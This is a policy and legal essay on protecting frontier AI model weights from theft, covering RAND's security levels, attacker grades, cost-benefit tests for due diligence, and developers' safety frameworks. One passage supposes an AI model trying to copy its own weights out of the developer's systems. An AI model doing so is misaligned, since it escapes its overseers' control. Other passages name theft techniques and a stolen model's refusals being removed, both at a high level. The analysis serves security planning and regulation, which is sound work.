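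Refusals make the results harder to apply to a stolen model, because a thief could remove them. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about biological threats, Astra scored 63%, below the expert mark of 80%. Many of its failures were refusals, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Without refusals, the stolen model would probably score between 63% and 90%. OpenAI rates Astra High, but not Critical, in biology and chemistry. It defines High as meaningful help to novices with known threats.

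### A copy that nobody can recall

A developer cannot repair or withdraw a stolen copy, and the thief may pass it on. CFG says open-weight models have "no undo button", and the same is true of stolen weights.

Theft makes any mistake in the original risk assessment more harmful. Suppose a developer judges a model fairly harmless and protects it accordingly, and the weights are stolen. A year later, researchers find a prompting method that brings out a dangerous ability. The developer can change the version it serves, but the thief can still use the method on the stolen copy.

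Some of the danger from stolen weights fades over time. Software companies fix flaws, so the attacks a model already knows become outdated, but the model keeps its skill at finding new ones. Biological knowledge probably stays useful for longer, because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be fixed as easily as software flaws.

### What if everyone will have it soon?

The best argument for worrying less about theft is that the thief's advantage does not last. CFG cites a 2024 report in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In May 2026 Epoch put the gap at about four months. With that gap, a thief who needed a month to get a stolen model running well would have about three months before anyone could download a comparable one.

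On this view, a state that makes a developer spend heavily on security, and perhaps slow its research, only briefly delays others from getting the same abilities. The stolen copy cannot be recalled, but that hardly matters once free models are as capable. The neighbouring states that the duty is meant to protect will soon face the same abilities anyway, from people using those free models.

This argument is probably right for most of what a model does. A thief who gets a better writing assistant four months early harms little besides the developer's business. The argument is less convincing for the abilities that make theft dangerous.

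Defenders are supposed to use those few months to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to partners who maintain critical software, and OpenAI is giving a small group of testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities before extending it to more defenders. If someone steals the weights at the start of that period, attackers get the tools before the flaws are fixed. Much of the harm from a stolen hacking model could therefore occur within the four months.

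With biological weapons, a short lead could be enough, because someone who used the stolen model to design a pathogen in that time would still have the design after everyone else caught up. A state that had broken into a developer's network might also steal later models, and if it could take each one, it would stay at the frontier.

A single figure for the gap between open and closed models may also be misleading for the abilities that could do harm. Epoch's 2024 range was wide because open models lagged much further on some tasks than on others, and a four-month gap in general ability could be longer for finding software flaws or designing proteins. The gap also depends on what open developers choose to publish. If they hold back their most dangerous models, the gap in those abilities will grow, and so will the value of stealing a closed model.

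The lag is therefore a better argument for letting a strict security requirement expire once an equally dangerous model is free to download than for never imposing one.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

A state that sponsors seabed mining may not respond to uncertainty like this by waiting for better studies. ITLOS's Chamber explained in its 2011 opinion that the mining regulations required sponsoring states to apply the precautionary approach in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The declaration was not binding, but the regulations made this part of it an obligation.

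In paragraph 131 the Chamber went further and held that the precautionary approach is also "an integral part" of a sponsoring state's general duty of due diligence, so the approach applies even where the regulations do not. A state breaches that duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" when the evidence about an activity's effects is insufficient. The state must also use its own law to make the companies it sponsors take the same approach.

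Parts of this reasoning apply well to stolen weights. The loss is irreversible, and a developer's own finding that its model has reached a dangerous threshold is surely a plausible indication of risk. If a government read OpenAI's announcement about Astra and did nothing because nobody had yet proved what a thief could do, it would be making the excuse that the Chamber rejected.

But the Chamber was dealing with the environment, and it pointed out that the Rio Declaration's wording is limited to environmental degradation. It saw only "a trend" towards making the precautionary approach part of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. The link with due diligence makes the approach easier to extend to AI, because a state that owes due diligence over weights arguably owes precaution as part of it.

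Precaution also has limits. The reference to cost-effective measures means that a state need not demand the most expensive security for every model that someone can imagine causing a disaster. There must be some indication of danger in the particular case.

### Grading each model

The harm that stolen weights could do appears to vary a great deal between models, even within the same company. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, but it treats Mythos 5 as past its first threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and Astra Critical in cybersecurity. A rule that set one level of security for every frontier model would require too much for Sonnet 5 or too little for Astra. The level each model needs depends on which attackers that level can stop.

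A grade should also be based on the weights rather than the product. A regulator that looked only at what Fable 5 does for its customers would miss the Mythos 5 abilities in the same file.

Timing also matters, because a thief can take a model before the public has heard of it. Almost four weeks before Astra's release on 3 September, OpenAI strengthened its weight protection and encryption for the model because it could not rule out the Critical rating. A regulator who waited until launch to grade Astra would have left it ungraded for those weeks.

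## What do the published security levels measure?

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts the attackers who might steal a model's weights into five grades by the people, time and money they can spend. It defines each of its five security levels as the protection a system needs to stop the matching grade. When the report came out, some developers had already promised to match their security to the danger of each model, but they had not yet set out concrete plans, and outsiders had no common terms for discussing such plans.

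### Building the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, according to its report's methods chapter (the conclusion gives 31). Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. More than half had worked for the kind of company that the levels would bind. They know best how developers use weights, but a court should not treat the result as wholly independent.

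The researchers used interviews and published sources to compile 38 *attack vectors*, techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. They range from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee, picking up a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and seizing the building with troops. RAND included a technique if it found evidence of real-world use. It also included attacks that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public proof. The list includes distillation, which doesn't require access to the weight file, so a law that adopted the levels in full would also regulate how many questions a customer may send to a model.

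The experts then scored how feasible each technique was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score estimates the chance that a single operation could succeed with the technique against an average technology company with only basic security. A technique succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, and reaching them may take several techniques in a row. The published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and most commented on only a minority of the techniques. The researchers discarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

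RAND largely used these scores to assign defences to security levels, placing each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the technique it was meant to stop. Eight of the 38 techniques scored 1 for the three lower grades of attacker and more than 1 for the state operations in the top two, so a developer worried only about criminals could ignore those eight. RAND then revised the lists over several rounds with the experts, partly to add overlapping layers of defence, so no formula produces the final lists.

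### Five grades of attacker

The grades run from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same organisation, reuses them unchanged.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
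| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

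The staff and budget in the third row describe an outside gang. An insider, such as a senior researcher, has far less money but is already in the building. RAND grouped the two because stopping either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

The budgets also understate what a state can do. A state agency may already own a tool for breaking into a common browser, and using it again costs little. Attackers in the two highest grades also have legal protection in their own countries and can intercept communications.

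The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The security levels therefore rank protection, but the steps between them are unequal. Moving from SL4 to SL5 means preparing for an attacker with a hundred times the money, so a regulator could not treat it as the same kind of improvement as moving from SL1 to SL2, where the budget grows only tenfold.

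### From SL1 to SL5

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs and more skilled hackers who attack at random. The developer requires a password and a second proof of identity, logs who opens sensitive files, and gives new employees basic security training. Many of the other SL1 controls come with ordinary commercial products.

SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort. The developer keeps the weights on servers, not laptops, encrypts them whenever they move, and has outsiders review its security. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

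At SL3, the system should withstand attacks by crime syndicates and by the developer's employees. Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. A first-rate outside team, with access to the designs and the code, tries to break in. The developer maintains two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

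SL4 is meant to withstand most standard operations by the leading state agencies, and it requires four independent layers of security. At critical points, the developer stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware, since such agencies may know of flaws that nobody else has found. It adopts confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running, and it physically limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, a thief would need nearly four months to remove one terabyte, which might give the developer time to notice.

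SL5 requires eight layers of security. Outside production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and nobody enters the room unsupervised. In 2024 RAND thought that no developer could yet reach this level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is now enough to reach it at purpose-built sites, if their operators accept severe limits on connectivity and software.

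The definitions are cautious. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop their attackers, and from SL2 upwards most definitions cover stopping only "most" attempts. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations in question, so its definition describes what someone could argue as much as what the system can do.

Even a strong system may fail if it is attacked often enough. Suppose a system stops 95% of the OC4 operations against it. If a state tries 20 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers and defenders both learn, but the leading states can each run more than 100 such operations a year across all their targets. Neither a theft nor a year without one would therefore prove whether a developer had reached SL4, which suits an obligation of conduct.

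### An outcome and a list

"SL3" can mean either an outcome, in which the system resists crime syndicates and insiders, or the list of controls that RAND estimates to be the minimum for that outcome. RAND calls this list a benchmark. It offers its benchmarks as a starting point and describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

A developer could have every control on the list and still fail to protect its weights. For example, a company might have all the controls for SL3, including software that searches its network for stray copies of the weights. A researcher compresses the weights into an unusual format for an experiment and forgets to delete the file. The search software doesn't recognise the format, so the copy stays on a poorly protected test server. A criminal group then breaks into the server and steals the weights. An auditor who visited the week before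 could have correctly confirmed that every control was in place. RAND warns more generally that a less secure copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence, and that spending more on one kind of protection does not make up for a gap in another.

A developer could also resist the attackers a level describes without taking every measure on that level's list. For example, a developer that kept an unreleased model on a few machines in a locked room, with no network connection and two trusted operators, might resist a crime syndicate quite well without paying outsiders to report flaws, a measure listed from SL2 upward.

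*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of companies' safety policies, quotes one developer whose policy follows the goals and principles of RAND's security levels but not the concrete measures.

 

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also criticises one developer's promise of security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" as vague. An outsider can check whether a company has followed a list of measures much more easily than whether it has honoured a principle. The developer still has a fair reason not to commit to RAND's list, which dates from 2024 and may not suit its systems or today's attacks.

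If a licence required "SL3" without saying whether it meant the outcome or the list of controls, the first theft would invite a dispute. The regulator would argue that the developer had fallen short because a gang of ten got in, and the developer would argue that it had complied because it completed the checklist.

### Filling in the controls

The 2024 list for Security Level 3 (SL3) included entries as vague as "general increased capacity" for the security team, which would be hard to audit. Researchers have since tried to make the lists more precise. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors, and aims to let a developer introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. The researchers adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and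 Technology (NIST) publishes for protecting information systems.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) began the same work for the highest level. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026 and posted online in May. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip features and staff vetting.

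The draft is an *overlay* on the NIST catalogue, meaning it keeps the catalogue's controls and adds to them. Many of those controls leave blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one requires pairs of interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance to and exit from the zones that hold protected information. Another requires organisations to block all software they have not approved. The overlay also requires code to pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run near the weights, and bans writing code interactively there.

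The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that already has no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave it. Data sent over encrypted links between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge open questions, including whether even two such devices can protect a long-distance link against a state, and whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

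Other parts of the draft would need changes before a legislature could rely on them. Where the draft leaves a blank unfilled, each organisation chooses its own value. The organisation also decides which of its models are dangerous enough to need SL5, and its own chief security officer or site security manager can accredit the building. That is reasonable in a plan that companies follow voluntarily, but a legal duty could not leave so many decisions to the company bound by it.

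Official American guidance is also unfinished. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a draft NIST publication on AI data centres that was open for comment until 25 September 2026 and would be voluntary for private companies.

### What weight security leaves out

The 2024 levels cover almost only theft of the weights. RAND excluded sabotage of a model, most misuse through its ordinary interface, plans for limiting the damage after a theft, and the know-how that went into building the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discussed that know-how in July 2026, calling it *algorithmic insights*. One of their examples is training a model on people's judgments of its answers, a method that made language models far more useful. Someone who had learned of it early could have used it on every model they built afterwards.

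Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is small and spreads among people. Stealing a frontier model means moving terabytes of data, while a researcher can reveal a training method over dinner at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, most carried over from the 2024 study. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, exploiting former employees, and coaxing secrets out of people in conversation.

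Five proposed insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are matched to the same grades of attacker as the levels for weights. At ISL2, a developer shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL3, it divides the research into formal compartments and tracks what passes between them. At ISL5, it may restrict travel and provide living quarters on site. These levels supplement those for weights, and a developer can choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

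A state with excellent weight security could still let a rival learn how to build an equally dangerous model. The rival would need chips, data and engineers to use that knowledge, so the harm would come later and less directly than from a stolen copy. Preventing the rival from learning these insights would also mean controlling what researchers say and where they go, which is much more intrusive than guarding a server. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a developer should protect. A legal duty limited to weights leaves this gap, but it is far easier to define and enforce than one that also covers insights.

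The draft for SL5 also considers an AI model that tries to steal its own weights by copying them out of the developer's systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat and expect defences against states to cover much of it, but their first version contains no measures aimed at it specifically.

### How far can a court trust the scale?

The levels are based on expert judgment, not on records of which defences stopped which attackers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Above that level, they disagreed about the basics. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. Because of these disagreements, each side in a lawsuit about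 SL4 could probably find a respectable expert to support its case.

A better record of past thefts would help, but a scale built only on known breaches would underestimate the most capable attackers. Many of the national security experts said that the public never learns of the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks. Expert judgment is thin evidence, but it is probably the best available for the higher levels.

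There also appears to be no accredited test for certifying a developer at a given level. RAND calls it "challenging and even controversial" to assess which real systems conform. For SL3, a regulator could come fairly close to testing the outcome by paying ten professionals up to $1 million to attack for several months, and giving some of them an employee's access. It could not do the same for SL5, because the attack would require 1,000 people with secret techniques and a budget of a billion dollars. The outcome is therefore hardest to test at the levels where experts also disagree most about the list.

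The outcome a security level describes can become harder to achieve over time, even if its list of controls stays the same. The definition of OC2 still describes one capable person with several weeks and $10,000, but that person can now buy help from AI models that did not exist in 2024. GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser shows how quickly the work of skilled specialists can become available to others, although the public version of Astra refuses such requests. The definition does not specify whether the attacker has an AI assistant. If so, a system must become stronger over time to stay at SL2, and a developer that installed every control on the 2024 list and then stopped would fall short of the outcome while still matching the list. RAND expected to correct the lists over time, so a law that cited them would need a way to incorporate those corrections.

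Most of the analysis of state attackers also assumes that a foreign state is stealing in secret. RAND warns that developers will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services carry out operations on their own soil. This omission is awkward for the duty between states, because the government that supervises the developer may be one of the attackers to plan for.

The levels are still better evidence that a developer was careless than that it was careful. RAND suggests using the lists to see whether an organisation consistently falls short of what experts expect or reaches the same goal by a different route. A developer that kept a dangerous model's weights on employees' laptops would fail SL2. The experts largely agreed on that level, so the developer would have trouble finding anyone to defend the practice in court.

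## Which security level would the risk call for?

If a licence required only that riskier models have stricter security, developers would have to guess what to build. To choose one of RAND's five security levels, a regulator could grade the model's dangerous abilities, identify who would want to steal the weights, find the level that would stop those attackers, and then weigh the burden of reaching that level against the harm it would prevent.

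No court has laid down this method, but it puts the factors that international courts already consider in an order that produces an answer.

### From abilities to attackers to a level

The regulator would grade the weights without their safeguards. Identifying the likely attackers takes more care, because whoever steals the weights may not be the one who does the harm. A crime syndicate with no use for biology might steal a model that is good at it and sell a copy to a small group that could never have broken in. If the regulator considered only whether the small group could break in, it would set the security level too low.

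Once the regulator knows which attackers to expect, it can use RAND's scale to choose the security level, which is SL3 for insiders and crime syndicates and SL4 or SL5 for leading state agencies. The choice between SL4 and SL5 depends on how badly a foreign government wants a particular model, and the regulator may have to ask its own intelligence services for an estimate.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends a similar pairing for company policies, in which a model that passes a danger threshold must also have protection that passes a matching threshold. To justify the pairing, a company would state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. All 12 companies in the review scored below 25% on this point, so their policies would be little help to a regulator deciding what chance of theft is acceptable.

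The first three steps leave out cost. On their own, they would require SL5 for any model that a top state might want badly enough, even if the protection cost more than the harm it prevented.

### The barge *Anna C*

American negligence law's well-known way of weighing a burden comes from an accident in New York Harbor. In January 1944, workers from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour. It broke loose with five other barges and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge's attendant, the bargee, had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

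The barge's owner wanted compensation for the sinking, so the court had to decide whether the owner was partly at fault for the bargee's absence. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is at fault if

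B < P × L

Judge Learned Hand put no numbers into this formula. He considered that the January days were short and that tugs were constantly moving barges in a crowded wartime harbour, so someone might well do the work carelessly. He also accepted that a bargee must be able to go ashore at times. He held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away.

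Hand noted that the danger varies with place and time and is greater, for example, when a storm threatens. A developer's duty would vary in the same way. A warning that a foreign agency was trying to recruit its engineers would raise P, and a new finding about what the model can do would raise L.

### Putting numbers in

A precaution rarely removes a danger completely, so the right-hand side of the formula should include only the loss the precaution prevents. For a choice between two security levels, this loss is the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by the harm a theft would cause.

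Suppose a developer can protect a model at SL2, SL3 or SL4. The figures in this example are invented. The last two columns show the yearly cost of security plus the expected loss, which is the chance of theft multiplied by the harm.

| Level | Chance of theft in a year | Yearly cost | Total if a theft does $20bn of harm | Total if a theft does $60bn of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 10% | $50m | $2.05bn | $6.05bn |
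| SL3 | 4% | $300m | $1.1bn | $2.7bn |
| SL4 | 1% | $1bn | $1.2bn | $1.6bn |

Moving from SL2 to SL3 lowers the chance of theft by six percentage points. If a theft would do $20 billion of harm, the move averts an expected $1.2 billion of harm a year for an extra $250 million, so due diligence calls for SL3. Moving on to SL4 lowers the chance by another three points. That averts an expected $600 million for an extra $700 million, so due diligence doesn't require going beyond SL3.

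If a theft would do $60 billion of harm, cutting its probability by the same three percentage points averts $1.8 billion of expected harm for the same $700 million, so due diligence requires SL4. The threshold is about $23 billion of harm, where 3% of the harm equals $700 million.

The regulator has to compare each level with the one just below it. At $20 billion, SL4 would look due if compared directly with SL2, because it would avert $1.8 billion for an extra $950 million. But SL3 provides two-thirds of that benefit for about a quarter of the extra cost.

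Each level also combines many precautions, whereas Hand was considering only one, keeping a bargee on board. Some parts of SL4 may be worth their cost even when the whole level is not. For example, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes moving from SL3 towards SL4 by checking inference, the ordinary running of a trained model. The aim is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. If such a check turned out to be cheap, the law might require a developer at SL3 to adopt it without requiring the rest of SL4.

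### How far to trust the sum

Nobody knows the probabilities, and small errors can change the answer. If the chance of theft at SL3 were 5% instead of 4%, moving to SL4 would avert $800 million in expected harm in the $20 billion case, and due diligence would require the move. No expert could reliably tell a 4% chance from a 5% one, so each side in a lawsuit could pick the figure that suited it.

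Larger differences are more reliable. In the $60 billion case, SL4 is warranted if it lowers the chance of theft by more than about 1.2 percentage points, so the experts' estimates could be far off and still lead to the right conclusion. A regulator could therefore use a range of estimates and check whether the conclusion holds across it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to keep track of important risks even when they cannot yet measure them. That is better than leaving an unknown risk out of the calculation, which treats it as zero.

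The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose $3 billion of the $20 billion would fall on the developer itself and the rest on others. A developer that counted only its own losses would find that SL3 cost $250 million and averted $180 million in losses, so it would stay at SL2. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who helped write RAND's 2024 report, gives this as one reason companies invest too little in security. Nevo points out that if a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

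A government can make the same mistake on a larger scale. If a theft would do $40 billion of harm, half of it abroad, a regulator that counted only the harm at home would choose SL3. Counting all the harm would require SL4, which would avert $1.2 billion of expected harm at a cost of $700 million. Since a state would owe the duty of diligence to other states, ignoring the harm to them would defeat the duty's purpose.

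Rare catastrophes are harder to account for. Suppose that one theft in a thousand would lead to a disaster costing $5 trillion. That would add $5 billion to the average loss, enough to push a $20 billion loss past the threshold for SL4. If the chance were one in ten thousand, it would add only $500 million, and SL3 would still be enough. The decision could therefore depend on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. Many people would also pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster from which a society could not recover, and the formula does not include that preference.

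International due diligence also requires more than a pure cost-benefit test would. On Hand's formula alone, a state could expose its neighbours to any danger that would cost its own companies more to prevent than the neighbours stood to lose. The duty to prevent significant harm starts from the neighbours' interest in not being harmed, and the courts say it requires a state's "utmost" effort. Cost still has some weight in deciding what is reasonable for a given state.

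The formula should probably be treated as a minimum. A state that let a developer skip a precaution clearly worth its cost would struggle to show that it had made its best effort. But the state might still have to ensure that a precaution was taken even if it cost somewhat more than the expected loss it averted, especially where the possible harm was catastrophic and the state could easily afford the precaution.

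### What developers have proposed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains one of the clearest published mappings from dangerous abilities to security levels. The company recommends a minimum level for each ability, which it thinks the whole industry should apply. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, introduced a grade between RAND's second and third levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, describes this as raising the standard for misuse risks.

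The new grade, SL2+, adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and staff who can respond to a break-in at any hour. RAND designed SL3 to stop much the same attackers. Google DeepMind's SL3 may add measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own and to keep data from leaving, so SL2+ appears to address SL3's attackers with fewer defences.

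| Ability | Recommended level | Reason against a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with low or moderate resources to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | Such people are unlikely to be as good at theft as an OC3 group |
| Greatly helping with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation can limit the harm |
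| Manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | SL2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Speeding up AI progress substantially | SL3 | The speed-up comes from whole systems, so the weights alone are worth less |
| Doing the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4 | None; the danger justifies substantial costs |

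Google DeepMind weighs the harm against what it calls "costs to innovation", much as Hand did, but gives no figures. Its reasoning on weapons has a gap because, although the people the model would help most may indeed be unskilled thieves, a syndicate could steal the weights for them.

Google DeepMind's reasoning on cyberattacks is more surprising. The company accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, yet it recommends a security level that is not designed to stop them. Because it relies on society adapting after a theft, the burden of stronger security determines its recommendation, even though the likely attackers would justify SL4. That could be right, but it depends on how fast defenders can fix their software, which the company does not estimate.

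The recommendations also have exceptions. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if other developers apply the same level to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Comparing models makes sense when an equally dangerous one is already free to download, but less so when the others are closed but badly guarded, because one developer's carelessness could then lower the standard for the rest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

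Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends SL4 sooner. For models that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, without naming a RAND level. Once a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It recommends the same for a model that fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development. Google DeepMind would accept SL3 for a substantial acceleration of AI progress, but the two companies define their thresholds differently and may mean different degrees of acceleration.

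These are Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, and the company does not promise to follow them on its own, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. The recommendations are still useful to a regulator, because a developer that has publicly recommended SL4 for a given danger could hardly argue that SL4 is excessive, though it can still argue that a rule should bind its rivals too.

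Anthropic also makes the level depend on diplomacy. Developers would need to defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible international safety regime, but members of such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats. If the United States and China both joined the same regime, the required level might fall. A regulator should be cautious about lowering the level on this basis, because a promise not to spy is very hard to verify.

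### The case for SL3

The strongest models a regulator would have to grade today include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The case for SL3 for both models is partly practical. A developer could reach SL3 within about a year, and experts disagree much less about it than about the higher levels.

SL3 also protects against the thieves most likely to spread a copy. A gang would probably want to sell the weights or use them for extortion, and an insider with a grudge might publish them. In the invented example, due diligence requires SL3 if a theft would do more than about $4.2 billion of harm, which is a low threshold for a model that can write working attacks on widely used software.

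SL3 is not designed to stop states, and Anthropic concedes that a determined state might get hold of Mythos 5. A government that settled for SL3 would accept that risk on behalf of other countries.

### The case for SL4

Astra's hacking abilities are useful to the agencies that SL4 is designed to stop. An agency that steals software flaws and buys them from brokers would also want a model that finds them. The first three steps of the method therefore lead to SL4 for Astra, and only the burden could justify a lower level.

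Google DeepMind's argument that society can adapt is the best reply, but it is weakest when a model is new, before defenders have had time to use the model. A regulator could therefore require SL4 for a limited period and review the requirement every few months.

For Mythos 5, the argument rests more on biology and is less certain. Under Anthropic's recommendations, SL4 would apply only if the model could replace the rare experts. Anthropic thinks it cannot, but is less sure than before. The precautionary approach, if it applies here, would favour SL4 in such a close case, because the developer could lower its security later but could not recover a stolen copy.

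On this evidence, SL3 looks like a sensible minimum for both models, and SL4 looks like a better choice for Astra. The main doubt about SL4 is its actual cost, since the example's figure of a billion dollars a year is invented.

### The case for SL5

SL4 would probably not keep out a state's top agencies if they made Astra a priority. This is the argument for SL5, and it gets stronger as models become more important to military power. Nevo argues that if American national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years from being able to do so. Starting work on SL5 only once a model clearly needs it would therefore be too late.

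However, SL5 is much more expensive. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. Suppose, again with invented figures, that SL5 cost $3 billion a year more than SL4 and lowered the annual chance of theft from 1% to 0.2%. A theft would have to do more than $375 billion of harm before due diligence required SL5. The threshold is so high partly because SL4 already removes most of the danger in this example. If SL4 were much less effective against top agencies than the example assumes, the threshold would fall.

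Nevo proposes making SL5 available as an option, rather than having developers adopt it for every model now. This would involve developing the technology and building small pilot facilities that can run trained models. Such a facility could also house a model whose dangerous abilities were discovered only after training. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the leaders of the SL5 Task Force, also describes the group's aim as making SL5 available as an option. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, recommends guidelines for protecting weights and a government facility in which to prototype them.

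A state could have a legal duty to prepare for SL5 well before any developer had a duty to use it. Preparation costs far less, and only a government can do some of it, such as sharing military technology that prevents tampering with hardware.

### The cost of slower research

The main objection to SL4 and SL5 is that they slow research down. Engineers who cannot open the weights on their own machines or install new software without approval get less done. A developer that falls behind may lose customers, and a country whose developers fall behind may lose influence over how others use the technology.

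On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pre-training is the main and most expensive stage of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment with human values. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he might extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy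 him.

Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading developer can tolerate a delay of this kind. It doesn't show how much time weight security needs, because Anthropic was also working on alignment and did not say how long each task took.

Delay could easily outweigh the other costs. If slower research added $2 billion a year to the cost of SL4 in the invented example, the law would require SL4 only if the harm exceeded $90 billion, instead of $23 billion. A regulator should be careful about which losses it counts. When a developer loses customers to a rival at home, the rival gains what the developer loses, and society may be no worse off. If the same rule binds both companies, neither falls behind the other. The loss to society is that useful models arrive later, but the delay also postpones dangerous abilities and gives defenders more time.

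A foreign rival is a harder problem because a state cannot bind it with its own laws. Amodei estimates that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a single six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But a theft could wipe out all of it. A government that wants to stay ahead therefore has its own reason to pay for security, and has a weak case for telling its neighbours that the same security costs too much.

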